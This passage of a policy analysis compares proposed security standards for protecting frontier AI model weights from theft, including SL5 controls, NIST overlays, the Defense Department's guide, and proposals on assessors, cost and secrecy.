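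Even if the stored weights are encrypted, an administrator may still be able to read them on the servers that run the model. To prevent this, the Task Force's SC-49 control would have the AI chip decrypt the weights internally and block the rest of the server from accessing its memory. An administrator with full control of the server could not override this.

Developers can't buy such chips today. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and commercial chip makers don't design their chips to resist physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add a security feature, so the Task Force wants developers to start negotiating now.

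### The cap on outbound bandwidth

FedRAMP lets providers choose how to meet SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, but Thiergart and colleagues specify hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave the enclave. This limit slows every transfer, so it slows a theft even when monitoring software fails to detect it.

They don't give a number for the cap, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants a theft to take. They do suggest ways to send out less data so that the cap can be lower, such as removing the tokens in which a model reasons before it answers. The table applies this to the earlier example of a cluster that produces a million tokens per second and holds a one-terabyte weight file.

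| What leaves the enclave | Capacity needed | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 32 megabits per second | 2.9 days |
| Final answers, if they are one token in ten | 3.2 megabits per second | 29 days |
| Summaries, at one token in a hundred | 320 kilobits per second | 290 days |

Someone would probably notice a thief who used the entire connection, because none would be left for ordinary work. Stealing the weights with only a tenth of it would take almost eight years in the last case, and by then the model would be long out of date.

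The cap works only if a model's weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. The Task Force acknowledges this and says developers would otherwise need different controls. Developers would also have to use encrypted portable drives for any transfer too large for the network, so the rules on who may make such a transfer become critical. Under AC-3(2), two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must be from the most heavily vetted group of staff.

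These rules conflict with how some companies train their largest models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that Microsoft links data centers in different places with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together. The Task Force admits that its rules may make such training infeasible. It speculates that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media, and has asked for better ideas.

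### Buildings and staff

The construction rules come from ICD 705, the directive that US intelligence agencies follow when they build rooms for their most sensitive material. All equipment on the SL5 network must be in "Red Zones" with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, soundproofing, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

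Red Zones also need shielding because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a nearby spy might use to recover information. Most commercial data centers have no similar shielding. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on these emissions outside classified settings. The rules would also apply to any office on the network, so a researcher in San Francisco could not work on the network from an ordinary desk.

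The Task Force assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels and sets the intervals between screenings itself, from 18 months at the lowest level to 13 months at the highest. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances. People at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

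Rescreening staff at least every 18 months would help detect a researcher whom a foreign intelligence service recruits two years after hiring. But a company can't search intelligence files, and the Task Force doubts that private vetting is enough against this kind of attacker. It also lists as unresolved how far state law lets employers in California and Illinois monitor their staff, and how to screen people who are not US citizens. Both questions matter to companies based in San Francisco that recruit worldwide.

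### Why the starting point matters

An overlay is incomplete without the baseline it builds on. The 43 SL5 controls include none from the families on audit logs, incident response or risk assessment (which covers vulnerability scanning). A developer that adopted only those 43 could have a shielded, windowless building without keeping any security logs.

An earlier draft, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, dealt with this by starting from IL6, the Defense Department's level for secret data. It defines IL6 as four layers:

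1. FedRAMP High
2. CNSSI 1253, the government's instruction for selecting controls for national security systems
3. an overlay for classified information
4. FedRAMP+, the Defense Department's additions to FedRAMP

When two layers conflict, the later one applies. The draft then changes some selections and adds new controls for SL5. Users can also switch on optional sets for further assumptions, for example that the AI itself is an insider threat or that construction firms are untrustworthy. Two other options were still placeholders.

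Thiergart and colleagues still intend to base the complete standard on IL6 but have left the detailed mapping to later versions. The mapping won't be simple, because IL6 relies on things a private company can't arrange by itself, above all security clearances. The published version uses the company's highest sensitivity level in place of clearances.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's High baseline until there is a standard specifically for AI data centers. NIST itself started from Moderate. Starting from a lower baseline would be easier for developers, but the overlay would then have to correct more weaknesses.

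### NIST's overlays

In October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of September 29 required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST has not altered its earlier publications, so both names appear in its documents. "SI" also now has two meanings, because it was already the catalog's code for system and information integrity.

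NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned overlays. Four are for organizations that use AI and cover generative models, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents. The fifth is for developers and is the most relevant to model weights.

NIST had not published a draft of the developer overlay when it updated that page on October 20. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the overlay as a mapping between SP 800-53 and two documents for AI developers, "resources pending". One identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security, and the other concerns the misuse of powerful models. Such a mapping would help developers find the relevant controls but might not add requirements.

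The page listed an August 2025 concept paper and a January 2026 outline of the overlay for predictive AI. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to release full drafts of that overlay and a general introduction by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. NIST assumes in the outline that the organization has already applied the Moderate baseline, but it asked for comments on that choice and plans to revisit it.

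NIST's plans for SC-7(10) differ greatly from the SL5 standard. The outline adds explanatory text to the control but no new requirement, and it doesn't fill in the blank. The text is mainly about attackers who extract information by querying a deployed model. NIST also suggests that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it.

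That assumption is reasonable for the outline's two examples, software that predicts machinery failures and software that screens job applicants. It would be a bad one for a frontier developer, whose most valuable weights may be unreleased checkpoints on a research cluster. If NIST carried it over into the developer overlay, the overlay would be weakest for the weights most worth stealing.

Other parts of the outline would transfer better. For AC-6 (least privilege), NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, with access only to specific datasets and model files. This would limit what an intruder could reach by taking over one automated process.

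NIST is also working on security for the data centers that hold the weights. In a July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson name model theft as a major threat and mention that high-security sites can limit the speed of their outgoing connections. They found no established standards specifically for AI data center security. Their draft is a starting point for future guidelines on the computing environment and leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to a related project.

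### The Defense Department's guide

The Defense Department's July 2025 tailoring guide for AI uses existing controls rather than a new set (DoD, 2025). It starts from CNSSI 1253 and matches those controls to threats at each stage of an AI system's life. The department describes the guide as best practice and lets each of its organizations select what is appropriate and feasible.

Unlike the SL5 standard, the guide is part of a process in which an official can refuse to authorize a system. Every defense AI system still needs an assessment and that official's authorization, and any departure from the normal controls goes into a security plan for the official to consider. But the guide applies only to systems that the department runs or that others run on its behalf. In the earlier example of a developer working for the Navy, it might cover the enclave with the repair records, but it would not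 cover the research cluster.

### Proposals for assessors and authority

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) called for a national effort over two to three years, led from the White House. Nevo, who also led RAND's study of weight security, argues that companies won't invest enough by themselves because they bear only part of the harm from a theft. A company that spent heavily on security while its competitors did not would also fall behind.

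The plan includes research on safer chips and software, government-owned secure data centers, and quarterly test attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command. These teams would use undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and deception, and test what a rogue employee could do. Companies would have to fix critical findings quickly. Commercial testers can't reproduce some of these methods, so these tests would be far better evidence about SL5 than an ordinary audit.

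*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) mainly addresses secret tampering, but its recommendations also cover theft. It recommends that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write voluntary standards at three levels, corresponding to RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5. NIST would start with the lowest, since defenses for the upper two still need research. Audits would not be mandatory for companies, but agencies could use the levels as benchmarks when they buy AI.

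They also propose government-led test attacks, starting with one or two volunteers. By the third year, the tests could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts. They cite as precedent a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The results helped lead to what became Cyber Command.

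The table shows which parts of an accreditation each proposal would supply.

| Proposal | Controls for weights | Assessors | Who could refuse approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | A partial set | None specified | The developer's own security officer, for buildings |
| NIST's overlays | None yet for developers | None | No one |
| DoD's guide | Advice on existing controls | The department's usual process | A department official, for defense systems only |
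| Nevo's sprint | Tools and secure buildings | Government attack teams | Left open |
| Banerjee and Aarne's plan | Voluntary standards at three levels | Intelligence agencies and private specialists | Agencies, as buyers |

The last column is the weakest. According to NIST, organizations "are not required to use the provided overlays". The SL5 standard lets a company's chief security officer or a site's security manager accredit its Red Zones, whereas a government official accredits intelligence facilities. If the officer found a gap in the shielding a week before a major training run, refusing approval would leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle, and the officer's own employer would bear the loss. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

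It probably gives outsiders little assurance. FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High even though FedRAMP's reviewers, who did not work for Microsoft, lacked confidence in it. A company's own employee would find it harder to refuse approval. A contract rule under Section 1513 could give a government official the power to refuse, though only over companies that sell to the Defense Department. Officials might also use that power in unrelated disputes, a risk that Anthropic would take seriously after its own dispute with the department.

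### Cost and slower research

SL5 would be very expensive. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. They would also slow research, as the example of the researcher debugging a model shows, including some safety research, because studying a model's internal workings requires direct access to its weights. Banerjee and Aarne accept that current security measures may slow AI development.

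Nevo and the Task Force reply that developers should prepare the measures now and switch them on only if they become necessary. Nevo thinks having the option does not in itself slow AI progress.

This is a good answer for measures such as the ban on interactive coding, which a developer could introduce in weeks. It is less convincing for buildings and chips, which the Task Force prioritized because nobody can add them at short notice. A developer that wants the option in 2028 has to pay for much of it beforehand. Nevo suggests building small pilot sites that run models but don't train them as a cheaper first step. A pilot site could also be used in an emergency to hold a model that turned out to be dangerous.

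If all leading US developers faced the requirement, none would be at a disadvantage to the others for paying to meet it, but all would still be at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. That disadvantage has to be weighed against the chance that a foreign competitor steals the model.

### Checklists that age

AI systems change faster than standards bodies can write standards for them. NIST renamed its overlays before it had listed a complete draft of any of them. Guo and Tomlinson point out that the snapshots used in traditional audits suit AI poorly because developers update their models often. A developer could pass an assessment in March and have a new model, new servers and a new route out of the cluster by May.

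They recommend automated, real-time logging, similar to FedRAMP 20x's approach. This logging would help with controls that software can check, such as a list of permitted destinations.

Some controls also age much more slowly than others. The Task Force still relies on a 1992 document about electronic emissions, and thick walls will be useful whatever model they protect. The bandwidth cap needs more frequent review, because if developers learned to make equally capable models a tenth of the size, a thief could copy one through the same connection in a tenth of the time. A standard could instead set the minimum time a theft must take, such as two years, and require developers to recalculate the cap for every new model.

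### Few people who could judge such a site

An assessor of an SL5 site would need to understand radio shielding, chip design, staff vetting and how researchers use weights. FedRAMP's assessment teams often have three people, and CMMC already had too few assessors for much simpler networks. Banerjee and Aarne think teams with expertise in both state-level intrusion and machine learning are rare. They would have intelligence agencies attack the infrastructure and private specialists attack the models.

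This problem is more manageable because there are few sites. Suppose five developers had four such sites each, and a team needed three months to assess one. Five teams could then assess every site once a year. By contrast, tens of thousands of contractors might need CMMC certification. The government already has people who accredit buildings for intelligence work, though few of them will have examined an AI training cluster.

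The drawback of splitting the work is that neither team sees the whole system. Network specialists might find the enclave's boundary sound and model specialists might find its software sound, without either team checking who signs for the portable drives.

### Secrecy

A detailed report on a developer's defenses would greatly help a thief. Banerjee and Aarne therefore propose classifying the results of test attacks and sharing only anonymized lessons among the participating companies. But the public would then be unable to tell whether a developer had passed, failed, or, like GCC High, received approval because refusing was too disruptive.

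Officials could publish much more than a certificate without helping an attacker find the cameras or get past the guards. They could state which models and sites they tested, the date, the RAND security level they tested against, and whether the testers reached the weights. They could also say how many copies of those weights were on systems they had not examined.
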